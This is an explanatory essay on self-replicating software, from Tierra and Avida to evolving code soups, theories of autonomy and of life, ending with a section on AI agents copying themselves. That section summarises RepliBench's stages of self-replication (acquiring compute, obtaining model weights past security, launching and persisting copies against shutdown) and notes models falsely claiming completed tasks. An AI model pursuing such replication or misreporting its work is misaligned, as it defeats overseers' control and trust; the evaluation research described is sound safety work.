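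A more serious worry is that a virus's type depends on how somebody describes it. Webster and Malcolm accept this and say that they classify models of reproduction rather than reproducers. They even find this useful, because some antivirus monitors might detect only disk activity while others also detect requests to the operating system, and each monitor could have a model that matches what it detects.

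Webster goes further and calls the division between assisted and unassisted reproduction arbitrary. He proved that one can always merge a reproducer with its helpers into a larger reproducer that needs no help. But the proof relies on a broad definition, in which a thing reproduces if it is present at the start and again at the end. A pen that stays on a desk would qualify. So would a page merged with a photocopier, even though there is still only one photocopier afterwards. If reproduction has to result in an additional copy, the merged page and photocopier are not a reproducer.

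The four types are still unreliable for separating digital biota from other software. If the operating system counts as a helper, the file virus falls into Type IV with the photocopied page, and a worm would be grouped with the installed bot. In his thesis, Webster draws a simpler distinction that still holds, calling reproduction trivial only if the reproducer takes no part in it. Even when the operating system reads and writes every line, the virus runs the loop that goes through the lines and stops at the right place, while the page does nothing. Only a description that credits every step to the laws of nature would erase this difference, and such a description couldn't distinguish any program from another.

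### What "does not reproduce" can mean

Biota.org wrote that bots and software agents do not reproduce. The most useful reading is that such a program neither makes a working copy of itself nor triggers the making of one, with the operating system and the network treated as background for every program in the comparison. Biota.org can't have meant that only one copy of each program exists, and it can't sensibly have meant that these programs need help with copying, because viruses need help too.

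A program should count as setting off its own copying only if its instructions call for the copy, as when a virus passes its source code to a compiler. A candidate with a high score causes the outer program to copy it, and a useful bot causes people to install it. Richard Dawkins, whose classification Webster summarises, calls a replicator active if it affects its own chances of being copied, as both of these do. If affecting those chances were enough, every popular product would count as reproducing itself.

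Viruses and worms reproduce by this test, but installed bots and the candidates in an ordinary genetic algorithm do not. Biota.org still includes genetic algorithms in its list of digital biota.

Whether an AI agent reproduces has to be judged case by case. An agent reproduces when it copies its files to another machine and starts them there, but the same agent doesn't reproduce when it corrects a spreadsheet. Whether it can reproduce depends on its tools, its permissions and where its model is stored, and an operator may be able to change all of these without altering the model.

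## What it takes for copied programs to evolve

A computer worm that only makes exact copies of itself cannot evolve. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation and differential fitness, which means that some variants reproduce more than others. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* words the second condition more strictly, as heritable variation, which means that a copy must pass its differences on when it is copied in turn.

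A program can replicate and still fail either of the other conditions. Suppose a worm writes the date into each copy it makes. The copies differ, but each one gets a new date instead of its parent's, so the variation isn't heritable. Now suppose a copying error alters a message that the worm displays. The altered copy's descendants inherit the new message, but it doesn't affect how fast they spread. Selection can act only on a heritable change that affects how many copies survive. In an AI agent, such a change could be in the notes that it copies along with its harness.

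### Natural and artificial selection

A genetic algorithm meets all three conditions if copying by an outer program counts as replication, but its programmer chooses the scoring rule. Under natural selection, a variant becomes common because it leaves more surviving copies, without anyone scoring it.

Ray argued in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (1995) that without self-replication, the designer has to decide in advance how programs are selected. Schmidgall later made the same argument. Ray thought such selection "can never be as creative as natural selection".

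Self-replication and natural selection don't have to occur together. An outer program could copy whichever candidates win contests against each other, so the standard for being copied changes as the candidates do. Conversely, self-replicating programs can run in a system where an experimenter gives out rewards.

Ordinary genetic algorithms aren't digital biota, even though Biota.org listed them. The definition requires digital biota to copy themselves, and the candidates in a genetic algorithm don't. The candidates do evolve, but the definition makes evolution optional.

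Some unusual genetic algorithms might contain digital biota. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search, and that genetic programming, a kind of genetic algorithm whose candidates are programs, could evolve them further. Those programs qualify as digital biota because they copy themselves, even if a genetic algorithm evolves them.

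### Tierra and its parasites

Ray, who regarded self-replication and open-ended evolution as the marks of life, designed Tierra's virtual computer in 1989. He avoided real machine code partly for safety, because the real computer handles programs evolving on a virtual computer only as data.

He wrote the first organism, the ancestor, by hand. It had 80 instructions and did nothing except replicate. It found its beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, subtracted the two addresses to get its length, and requested a block of memory that size. It then copied itself one instruction at a time and gave the daughter its own virtual processor. The first replication took 839 steps.

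A memory of 60,000 instructions filled up with about 375 of these organisms and their unfinished daughters. From then on, a routine called the reaper removed organisms to make room. It tended to remove old ones and those whose instructions caused errors.

Mutations arose in two main ways. The system flipped a random bit somewhere in memory about once for every 10,000 instructions the organisms executed, and it also flipped a bit about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions they copied.

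Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. Ray traced one to a single flipped bit in instruction 42, which turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the organism's end. The mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its daughter had no copying routine. But Tierra let organisms run, though not overwrite, code in each other's memory. When the daughter searched for a copying routine, it found a neighbour's and ran that. The parasite still reproduces itself in the sense that matters for digital biota, because its own instructions call the copying routine.

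Ray hadn't specified any of the interactions that emerged among the organisms. Small parasites outcompeted their hosts until hosts became scarce. Then most parasites couldn't find a copying routine nearby and died, and the hosts recovered. Some organisms with 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite later got around that resistance. Other organisms captured parasites' processors and used them to copy themselves.

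In his runs that favoured small size, one replicator shrank to 22 instructions and needed only 146 steps to copy itself. But every run eventually stopped producing smaller organisms, some at 27 or 30 instructions.

### Complex functions in Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Its organisms copy themselves, as in Tierra, but they can get extra processor time by performing calculations. The experimenter decides which calculations to reward, so selection in Avida is partly artificial.

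Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study a problem Darwin had raised about organs like the eye. Such organs are too complex to appear all at once, so they must have evolved through intermediate stages. In Avida, unlike in the fossil record, the researchers could recover every stage.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor with 50 instructions. Fifteen of these instructions handled replication, and the rest did nothing. The ancestor couldn't perform any logic functions. Organisms that evolved one or more of nine such functions ran faster, by a factor of 2 for the simplest function and 32 for the hardest. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The organisms had only one type of logic instruction, and EQU requires using it at least five times in the right arrangement.

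EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations over nearly 16,000 generations, counted at the ancestor's speed. In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded EQU but none of the simpler functions, and EQU never evolved, even though those populations produced more genetic variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). When the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, EQU evolved in 124 of 360 populations. EQU therefore needed rewards for some simpler functions, but not for any particular one.

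In the population that the researchers analysed most closely, EQU appeared after 111 genetic changes along the line of descent, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The change just before EQU more than halved the organism's fitness by disabling a simpler function, but when they reversed that change, EQU disappeared.

Lenski and colleagues rewarded useful steps on the way to EQU, which could be criticized as making the outcome too easy. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a good answer for a test of Darwin's idea, but the rewards limit what the experiment implies about programs loose on a network, where nobody has set up a series of rewards.

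### How many copying errors a lineage can survive

Copying errors supply variation, but too many of them destroy what earlier generations passed on. Suppose a program of L instructions makes w copies before the system deletes it, and each instruction mutates independently with probability m whenever the program copies itself. A single instruction comes through unchanged with probability 1 − m, so the whole program does with probability (1 − m)^L. On average, each program leaves w(1 − m)^L exact copies. If that number is below 1, there are fewer exact copies in every generation until none remain. They persist only if

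w(1 − m)^L > 1

So m must be less than 1 − w^(−1/L), which is roughly the natural logarithm of w divided by L for a long program. With w = 2, the limit on the mutation rate is about 0.86% per instruction for a program of 80 instructions and about 0.007% for one of 10,000.

Tierra's usual copying error rate, at most about 0.1% per instruction, was well below the limit for its ancestor. Ray also tried much higher rates, and populations often died out when mutation affected half or all of the organisms in each generation. This fits the condition, since w must exceed 2 for exact copies to persist if half of all copies contain a mutation. Some of these populations survived, probably because a population can persist without exact copies.

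A lineage needs working copies, and some mutations are harmless. If only E of the L instructions are essential, the condition for working copies becomes

w(1 − m)^E > 1

*The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes an Avida ancestor with 100 instructions, about 15 of them essential for replication, and an average of 0.85 mutations per generation. If each instruction has a 0.85% chance of mutating, about 43% of copies are exact. An organism that makes two copies (w = 2) would then average only 0.85 exact copies, and the original sequence would disappear. But about 88% of copies would keep all 15 essential instructions, so each organism would average 1.76 working copies.

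This calculation is a little optimistic, since a mutation can turn a do-nothing instruction into a damaging one. Many mutations also fall between harmless and fatal. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* notes that some only slow replication, which lowers w in this model.

Harmless mutations help longer programs as well. If nine in ten mutations to the program of 10,000 instructions were harmless, its limit would rise tenfold, to about 0.07%.

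### Why ordinary viruses hardly evolve

Computers copy files almost perfectly, so a computer virus easily stays below the limit but has almost no mutations to evolve with.

Adding random errors wouldn't help much, because ordinary machine code is brittle (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011, *Darwin Inside the Machines*). In languages built for artificial life, several percent to tens of percent of mutations leave a program that still works. The x86 code used by most PCs of the time tolerated changes to only a fraction of a percent of a program, so E in the survival condition is almost as large as L.

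Ray suspected that the numbers inside machine instructions were a major cause. An ordinary instruction may contain a value or a memory address, so there can be tens of thousands to billions of different instructions. A random change to an address can send the program to the wrong place. Tierra had just 32 instructions, all valid, and its programs located code by matching patterns instead of using addresses. Ray said he had no data to show which of these features made the language evolvable.

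Computer viruses that rewrite their own code vary a great deal, but the copies still do the same things. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this "cryptic variation". They argue that the copies reproduce equally well, so selection can't favor any of them over the others.

That seems slightly too strong, because an antivirus scanner might recognise one version of a virus and miss another. But if the virus scrambles its code afresh for every copy, its copies don't inherit the appearance that helped it survive.

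Iliopoulos and colleagues knew of failed attempts to write evolving malware but no successful ones. They didn't think a lack of time was the obstacle. One strain of *E. coli* bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, and the researchers estimated that a computer virus could go through that many in weeks.

They also found a few accidental exceptions. Random damage to a virus of the CIH family hit a nonessential part of its code and produced a new variant that still replicated. An error in Microsoft Word corrupted macro viruses, which are written in a document's scripting language, and created thousands of variants. Many still worked because their error handlers let the interpreter skip the damaged parts. These viruses could replicate as long as one copying command survived, which makes E close to 1. In another case, a virus called Pinfi infected worms,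 and the two spread together.

These accidents produced heritable variation without a programmer, but nothing like the 111 changes that led to EQU, in which new functions built on earlier ones.

### Replicators that arise from random code

People wrote the first replicators in Tierra and Avida. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether a replicator could arise without anyone writing it. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a minimal language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions.

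In each round, or epoch, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair into one string of 128 bytes, ran it and split it again, without scoring either program. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners. If one happened to copy itself into its partner's half, there were then two copies of it.

Replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutation, because programs still altered each other's code. Few replicators were present at the start, since only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 epochs, compared with 22% when the researchers added one handwritten replicator. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly through self-modification and interaction.

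But the experiment detected takeovers and not the moment when the first replicator appeared. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a group that includes two of the 2024 researchers, built a detector that tests individual programs. They then compared interaction with simply generating random programs:

| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
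| Interaction between programs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, at the frequencies that BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions or the value 64 | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it is the distance from the start of one program to the start of its partner, so the lowest figure depends on knowing the system. Uniform random bytes require no such knowledge, yet they took only about six times as many programs as interaction to find a replicator. This means interaction isn't an especially good way to find one, contrary to what the earlier experiment suggested.

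Replicators can't take over unless programs interact, because programs that mutate separately never overwrite each other. When Knierim and colleagues blocked interactions that combined pieces of code into longer copied strings, replicators still appeared but didn't take over.

Whether replicators arise depends on the programming language too. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions, though handwritten replicators spread quickly once added. The shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, and they suspect that this is too long to arise by chance.

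*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) added tasks to such a soup. It used 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes in the machine code of the Z80, a real processor emulated in software. The soup ran for a million epochs and was divided into 32 separate niches, each with its own polynomial to calculate. In every epoch, each program had a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte replaced at random.

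A program that calculated its polynomial correctly on three test inputs had up to a 100% chance of interacting with another program, with a deduction for slow calculations. A program that failed had a 30% chance. Passing the test did not itself copy a program, so copies of a program that could replicate soon replaced any that could only calculate.

The first successful replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because they had no room for anything else. Later, a more compact type took over. It used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so it needed only a few bytes. This left space for calculation and made it less vulnerable to mutation, as expected from the survival condition when E is smaller. The compact type also took over when the tasks had no effect on interaction, but more slowly.

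The niches also mattered. Each program had a 5% chance of drawing its partner from the whole population instead of from its neighbours, so solutions to easy polynomials could spread and become the basis for harder ones. Without this exchange, the populations solved no polynomials above first order.

In a control experiment, the system itself copied one program exactly over the other, as a genetic algorithm would. This changed how programs reproduced but kept the rule for choosing them, separating two things that Ray had treated together. Programs copied by the system solved more of the harder tasks. Self-replicating populations reached the same solutions by more varied routes, but that variety didn't make them better at the tasks. Self-replication may therefore be a handicap when the goal is to solve a set problem.

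### Variants written by a language model

Mutation doesn't have to be random either. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and revise programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. Most random changes to a warrior break it.

The researchers gave the model a manual for the game's language and asked it to improve an existing warrior. An outer program then ran battles and scored the results. It stored the best warrior for each combination of memory use and number of running processes, so one early success couldn't crowd out every other strategy.

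The researchers first evolved warriors separately against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 revisions per opponent. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones. A single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on average, which suggests that most had specialised against one opponent. A warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7%, so repeated revision and selection made a large difference.

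In a second experiment, with 96 separate runs, each new warrior fought the winners of earlier rounds. Over the rounds, the warriors did better against human-written opponents they hadn't fought before. Warriors from different runs also came to behave more alike, though their code stayed just as varied. This convergence was weak and showed up only in statistics across many runs.

Digital Red Queen is closer to a genetic algorithm than to digital biota, even though the opponents change from round to round. Some warriors copy themselves around the memory during a battle, so they are self-replicating programs while it lasts. But those copies are lost when the battle ends. The next generation comes from the stored text of a warrior, which the outer program selects and the model revises.

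The argument from brittle code is weaker when a language model writes the variants. The survival condition assumes blind errors, but a model can change many instructions together and has some chance of keeping the program working. People can use the same method to improve coding agents. In Core War, though, only the outer program could call the language model, and a warrior could not request a revision of itself.

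## Whose goals a program pursues, and whether it can be alive

Biota.org wrote that digital biota "live or die by their own decisions", whereas software agents and bots follow goals set from outside. Whether that is true depends on what "autonomy" means, and researchers use the word in at least four senses: running without supervision, controlling one's own actions, generating one's own goals, and maintaining oneself as living things do.

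### Four senses of autonomy

A program that runs without supervision is autonomous in the weakest sense. This kind of autonomy comes in degrees, and *Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, describes one way to measure it. An agent that makes every decision alone has complete autonomy. One that shares its decisions has less, depending on how many others take part, and one that only carries out commands has none. The owner can adjust how much autonomy the agent has, as an employer gives a new worker more freedom once the work goes well.

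Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguished executive autonomy, which is control over one's own actions, from motivational autonomy, which requires goals of one's own. A courier who chooses the route but not the address has executive autonomy over the delivery. Castelfranchi also argued that autonomy is a relation, and he explained in a later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), that a system is always autonomous from something in particular, for a particular goal and in a particular context. A computer worm, for example, can be autonomous from the owner of an infected computer but not from its author's plan.

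Luck and d'Inverno developed the idea of generating one's own goals into a three-level hierarchy. Objects are the lowest level, agents are objects with goals, and autonomous agents are agents with motivations. A motivation is a standing preference that gives rise to goals and doesn't derive from any other goal. Luck and colleagues give the example of greed, a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank. Agents can adopt goals from other agents, but the chain has to start with an agent that generates its own. Needing help to achieve its goals doesn't make that agent any less autonomous in this sense.

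The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that living things are autopoietic, or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually makes its own parts, and those parts keep the processes going and hold the system together as a distinct unit. A cell is autopoietic because it builds its own parts, including the membrane that encloses it. A clock is not, because it doesn't make its own gears. In *Computer Based Life, Possibilities and Impossibilities*, Dorin (1996) quotes Maturana and Varela's definition and applies it to software.

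The table applies the four senses to a worm, a Tierra organism and a coding agent.

| Sense of autonomy | Worm | Tierra organism | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without supervision | Yes, once someone releases it | Yes, inside the virtual machine | For the length of a task, if its user allows it |
| Controls its own actions | Partly. It picks targets by a rule its author fixed | Partly. What it does depends on the code it finds nearby | Yes. It plans its own steps |
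| Generates its own goals | No. It serves its author's purpose | Doubtful. Nobody gives it a task, but it may have no goals at all | Only smaller goals that serve the task |
| Maintains itself | No | No | No |

Biota.org counted worms as digital biota, but the first worms ran errands for the people who released them, as bots do. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) describes these worms, which John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto reported in 1982. They travelled between workstations, freeing storage space, shutting off idle machines and delivering mail. If worms are digital biota, then following outside goals can't distinguish agents from digital biota.

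The coding agent is hard to classify for a different reason. If a user asks it to make a program faster, it may decide to find the slowest function first and then rewrite it. Castelfranchi would call these instrumental goals, which a system finds by working out how to achieve another goal. They give the agent only executive autonomy.

But he also distinguishes goals written into a system, which give it no choice, from goals it adopts, such as orders it could disobey. An agent that can refuse a request seems closer to adopting its user's goal. Its motive for doing so would presumably come from preferences that the developer trained into the model. Luck and colleagues might accept such a motive, since their simple agent has built-in motivations such as safety and hunger. By their standard, an AI agent could be fully autonomous if its trained preferences led it to set goals beyond its task,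 even though someone else had instilled those preferences.

None of the three programs maintains itself. A worm replaces lost copies by making new ones, but no single copy rebuilds its own parts. Dorin rules out Tierra organisms because a person or a parent program produces their code, which then never changes. He finds a better candidate in the "spinner" from Conway's Game of Life, a row of three occupied cells that flips between horizontal and vertical, with each position producing the next. Dorin considers it autopoietic within its grid, though another occupied cell beside it can destroy it.

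It is questionable whether the spinner maintains itself, because the grid's rule produces every change in it. Webster and Malcolm classed gliders as trivial reproducers for that reason. Even if Dorin is right, a pattern that only flips passes the test, while organisms that evolved parasites and defences against them fail it. Self-maintenance is evidently different from the autonomy Biota.org had in mind.

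### Whether evolution gives programs their own goals

The Tierra organism has the best claim to goals of its own, because evolution shaped it. Ray (1993), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology*, called self-replication the "ultimate imperative" of evolution. An argument from that idea might go as follows:

1. If a behaviour exists because somebody wanted a program to achieve something, the goal is that person's.
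2. If a behaviour exists because it helped the program's ancestors leave more copies, and nobody asked for it, the goal is the program's own.
3. Natural selection produces behaviours that helped a program's ancestors leave more copies, without anyone asking for them.
4. Evolved programs therefore have goals of their own.

Ray designed the ancestor of Tierra's parasites to replicate, so he supplied their goal even though he did not plan the parasites themselves. Selection produced new ways to replicate, such as using a neighbour's copying routine.

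This objection is weaker against the soups of random code, where replicators arose without a handwritten ancestor. Researchers still chose the programming language and the rules of interaction, but designing an environment isn't the same as assigning a goal. A fish's search for food is its own even though the fish didn't choose to live in the sea.

The second premise is harder to defend. Castelfranchi lists selection, along with design and outside imposition, as a source of goals that a system is given. An evolved program did not choose to replicate, any more than a crawler chose to collect web pages. The premise shows that the goal belongs to nobody else, which doesn't make it the program's own.

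A digital organism may not have a goal at all. Castelfranchi distinguishes goal-directed systems, which represent a goal internally and regulate their actions by it, from goal-oriented ones, whose behaviour only serves a function. A Tierra organism carries out its copying routine without representing a future that has more copies in it. A coding agent, by contrast, has the task in its conversation and can check each result against it.

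So the evolved program has a function that nobody assigned, but probably no goal in Castelfranchi's sense. The coding agent has a goal that somebody else set. Biota.org's contrast is accurate for these two programs only if "own goals" means having no assigned task. That distinction is still useful, because a coding agent can finish its task and stop, whereas a Tierra organism has no task to finish.

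### Decisions and deaths

The phrase "their own decisions" has a similar weakness. Spafford describes viruses that wait for a certain date, watch for particular keystrokes or count the programs they have infected before doing anything more. Such a virus can act in different ways, but its author decided in advance which condition triggers which action. "Decision" may be just a metaphor here, since the code has no alternatives to consider when it runs.

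All software follows its instructions, so if following instructions ruled out decisions, no program would make any, and the word "decision" couldn't distinguish digital biota from agents. A more useful test is whether a program compares options before acting. A coding agent does this when it drafts two repairs and chooses the one that passes more tests, but a virus that checks the date does not. A Tierra organism doesn't either, because the alternatives in Tierra exist in different organisms and selection sorts them afterwards. By this test, the agents that Biota.org excluded make more decisions than most of the digital biota it included.

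Digital organisms also don't usually die by their own decisions. According to *introduction to digital evolution*, some systems remove organisms because of old age or starvation, and many remove them at random. In Tierra, an organism's behaviour made some difference, since causing errors tended to get it removed sooner. Biota.org may have meant only that nobody steps in to save or remove a particular organism. That would be accurate for Tierra, but it means only that the organisms run without supervision, as many bots do.

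### Ray's two criteria for life

Ray included only two properties of life on what he called his private list: self-replication and open-ended evolution. A worm that copies itself exactly has only the first, and an ordinary coding agent has neither. Tierra organisms replicate and evolve, but no finite run can prove that their evolution is open-ended.

Ray distrusted such lists and attributed his own to his biases as an evolutionary biologist. He imagined a machine conscious and intelligent enough to join as an equal in a debate about what life is. The machine would meet neither of his criteria, but he felt he couldn't deny that the process inside it was alive.

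He therefore suggested listing many properties unique to life and asking whether a system has a genuine instance of any of them. His examples were self-replication, evolution, flocking and consciousness. In a simulation, data in the computer might represent a mosquito or a tree. Ray considered his organisms instances of life rather than simulations because their data didn't represent anything else.

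This looser test fits Biota.org's mixed list better than his strict one. Worms qualify because they replicate, and Boids perhaps qualify because they flock. But a conscious AI that never reproduced would also qualify, and Biota.org would have classed it as an artificial intelligence.

### Spafford's review of computer viruses

Spafford used a longer list, nine properties of life from the researchers Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin, and checked computer viruses against each one. Viruses fitted several of the properties well. A virus stores the description it uses to copy itself, and it examines and alters its surroundings. Viruses were also growing in number, with the count of infected systems roughly doubling every year.

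Other properties of life fitted viruses only at first sight. The parts of a virus depend on one another, as an organism's do, and removing some of them usually stops it working. But Spafford thought viruses were more like simple machines in this respect, because someone can take a virus apart, put it back together later and run it again, which an organism wouldn't survive.

He had more serious doubts about reproduction, metabolism and evolution. He argued that the computer does the work of reproduction, just as someone has to build a photocopier from its blueprints. This resembles the argument that the operating system does the copying, and it is flawed for the same reason, since nothing reproduces itself by that standard.

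Spafford concluded that a computer virus has no metabolism, since the computer would use as much energy running a game or, in most systems of the time, running nothing at all. Ackley (2000) rejected this kind of reasoning in *Real artificial life*. He argued that a running program takes up physical space in memory and consumes energy, and that it doesn't matter that another program would have produced the same heat. Ray suggested a different comparison, in which the processor is the energy source and organisms compete for its time.

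On either answer, a computer virus has a metabolism if metabolism means using energy for its own activity, as Spafford described it. A cell also uses energy to rebuild itself, whereas a virus uses it to make copies and leaves its own code unchanged.

Spafford denied that viruses evolve, arguing that only programmers changed how viruses behaved. Two strains of a Macintosh virus did combine into new forms, but these usually could not reproduce. The macro viruses that Microsoft Word accidentally corrupted are better counterexamples, since many of the new variants could still reproduce.

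He also thought that a virus capable of evolving would probably be larger than the operating system it infected. Tierra's ancestor shows that an evolving program can be tiny, although it relied on a virtual machine to supply the mutations and on a language in which mutated programs could still work.

Spafford concluded that computer viruses are not alive and that nobody could make them alive without drastically changing the definition of life. He reviewed only viruses but thought many of his comments might also apply to worms.

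### Other verdicts on living software

Koh and Ling (2013), in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, reached the opposite conclusion. They mistakenly cite Spafford as having argued that viruses are alive. Their definition of life requires, among other things, a protective boundary, a program that can change, a source of energy and the ability to regenerate. A second clause also counts incomplete systems, such as biological viruses, if they can turn another system to their own purposes. They judge a virus in the code that starts up a computer to be as alive as a bacterium, because it can load itself, and consider other computer viruses at least as alive as biological ones.

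The beginning and end of a virus's code are not a convincing boundary, because they don't protect it from anything. The claim that a start-up virus loads itself is also unconvincing, since the computer's built-in software has to run it first.

Dorin rejected reproduction and evolution as tests for life. A mule is alive but can't reproduce, and a cell that came together by chance would be alive without having any ancestors. He accepted autopoiesis, in the form of chemical processes, as a necessary condition for life, which rules out every computer program.

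His argument relies partly on the claim that a program is a logical structure and not a physical thing, a claim Ackley considered a basic error. But Tierra organisms fail Dorin's test even inside their own virtual world, whether or not programs are physical. *Cyber-biology* suggests that putting digital biota inside a robot gives them a physical presence, but this wouldn't make them autopoietic, because the program would not produce or repair the robot's body.

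Ackley was more concerned with a different objection, that a computer model of a living thing is no more alive than a model of a hurricane is wet. His counterexample was the Melissa virus, which was reported to have infected more than 80,000 computers in under two weeks in 1999. Its spread alone clogged networks and disabled servers around the world, so it was more than a model. He asked whether anyone would really argue that it wasn't artificial life.

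The Melissa virus had real effects, which shows that a self-replicating program can be more than a simulation. Those effects don't prove that the virus was alive, since a payroll program has them too.

Ackley anticipated the objection that computer viruses copy themselves only in surroundings that do most of the copying. He replied that computers are like living cells in this respect, because both will copy and run almost any code that gets inside. Spafford had already pointed out, as a difficulty, that if viruses are alive, some part of their environment must be too. Ackley welcomed the idea and suggested that the whole network of computers might be artificial life.

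### Hossaini's warning about biological agency

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that lifelike machines are a nearer danger than highly intelligent ones. He was responding to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1960s prediction that intelligent machines would design still better machines until they left human intelligence far behind. Hossaini doubts that such machines would break free of human control, because intelligence doesn't motivate behaviour by itself and people have observed free, self-interested agency only in living things.

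Agency also existed in bacteria long before anything could reason. Hossaini cites research in which slime mould solved a notoriously hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. He also describes a crude robot with a simple neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. If such a robot could make its own replacements, he argues, it could spread harmfully without intelligence, as smallpox and zebra mussels do.

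Hossaini takes his definition of a biological agent from the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. Such an agent helps produce itself, can reproduce, and captures energy to keep itself going. Hossaini would like engineering standards to regulate machines that seek energy directly from their surroundings. He also proposes energy audits of digital systems and a search for emergent agency on the Internet, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life.

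Software can spread and do harm without meeting Hossaini's definition. Melissa, for example, ran on electricity that other people supplied. Software that merely copies itself has been a real danger for decades, and standards on gathering energy would do nothing about it. The danger from agents that capture their own energy is speculative, and Hossaini concedes that no framework exists for judging whether machines could evolve in this way. An intelligent system can also cause harm without a survival drive, while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it.

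Hossaini is more convincing when he warns that computer viruses could become dangerously unpredictable if they mutated spontaneously. But that would require heritable variation and selection, not metabolism.

Spafford's observation about viruses and games is a problem for Hossaini's energy audits. Modern processors use more power when busy, but a power reading alone can't show whether they are running a replicating program or a spreadsheet. He also suggests looking for unusual flows of information. That seems more promising, because a program that copies itself to another machine has to send data over the network.

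### Whether the boundary needs the word "alive"

Biota.org's boundary between digital biota and other software doesn't depend on calling any program alive. Dorin's definition of life excludes all programs, Koh and Ling's includes computer viruses, and Ray's strict list might include Tierra organisms. The programs behave the same way under all three, so a network administrator has to find every copy of a worm whether or not it counts as alive.

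The group's list is so mixed partly because people interested in artificial life studied very different programs for their resemblance to living things. The list makes sense as a survey of that field.

To distinguish digital biota from agents and bots, we need narrower questions, such as whether a program copies itself and whether anyone gave it a task. A password-stealing worm and a Tierra organism both copy themselves, but only the worm was given a task, so the answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other.

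## AI agents that copy themselves

Biota.org wrote in about 2000 that artificial intelligences, software agents and bots do not reproduce. That is still true of nearly all AI agents in everyday use, because a user, an event or the harness starts each instance. But researchers have asked agents to copy themselves to other machines, and some agents have succeeded.

Whether an agent has successfully copied itself depends on how much of it the copy must include. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete replica as one that includes the model's weights (the strengths of the network's connections), the application code and the software environment they run in. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai set a similar standard in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), which required the copy to do everything the original did,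 keep running and be separate from the original.

### Four stages of replication

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, breaks replication into four abilities. In general terms, a self-copying agent does the following:

1. It obtains computing resources, either by paying for a machine or by taking one over.
2. It obtains the files of its own model.
3. It starts a working copy on the new machine.
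4. It persists, which means that the copy keeps running even if people try to stop it.

How hard it is for an agent to get the files depends on the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an agent that uses one may already have the files on its own disk. The developers of closed models such as GPT and Claude keep the weights on secured servers, and an agent that uses one would have to get past that security to copy itself completely.

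The Institute tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks, such as opening an account with a simulated cloud provider or setting up copies that could then do the same task. It gives the total number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the families, and on the hardest versions of 9.

These scores measure the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so they can be much higher than the success rate for a single attempt. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded only 6.7% of the time would score 50%, since 1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 is about 0.5. Such a low success rate may be enough for an agent that can retry without anyone noticing, but not for one whose first failure raises an alarm.

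The models were good at dealing with cloud providers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at a test that required a fake photograph and identity document, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running or to get past realistic protections around a model's files.

RepliBench tests the abilities separately. The Institute argues that a model that can't do every component task probably can't replicate on its own, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do them all would succeed at the whole process. An agent with a 70% chance of completing each of four stages would get through all four only 24% of the time if it had one try at each.

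The scores may also understate what the models could do. Some models claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, and others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. The Institute saw a clear upward trend from older to newer models and expected better image generators to help models pass the identity check, so its results describe the models of early 2025 better than those of late 2026.

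### The Fudan experiment

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested self-replication from start to finish in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They used 32 openly available models and left out closed ones because a copy that relies on the developer's server isn't separate from the original.

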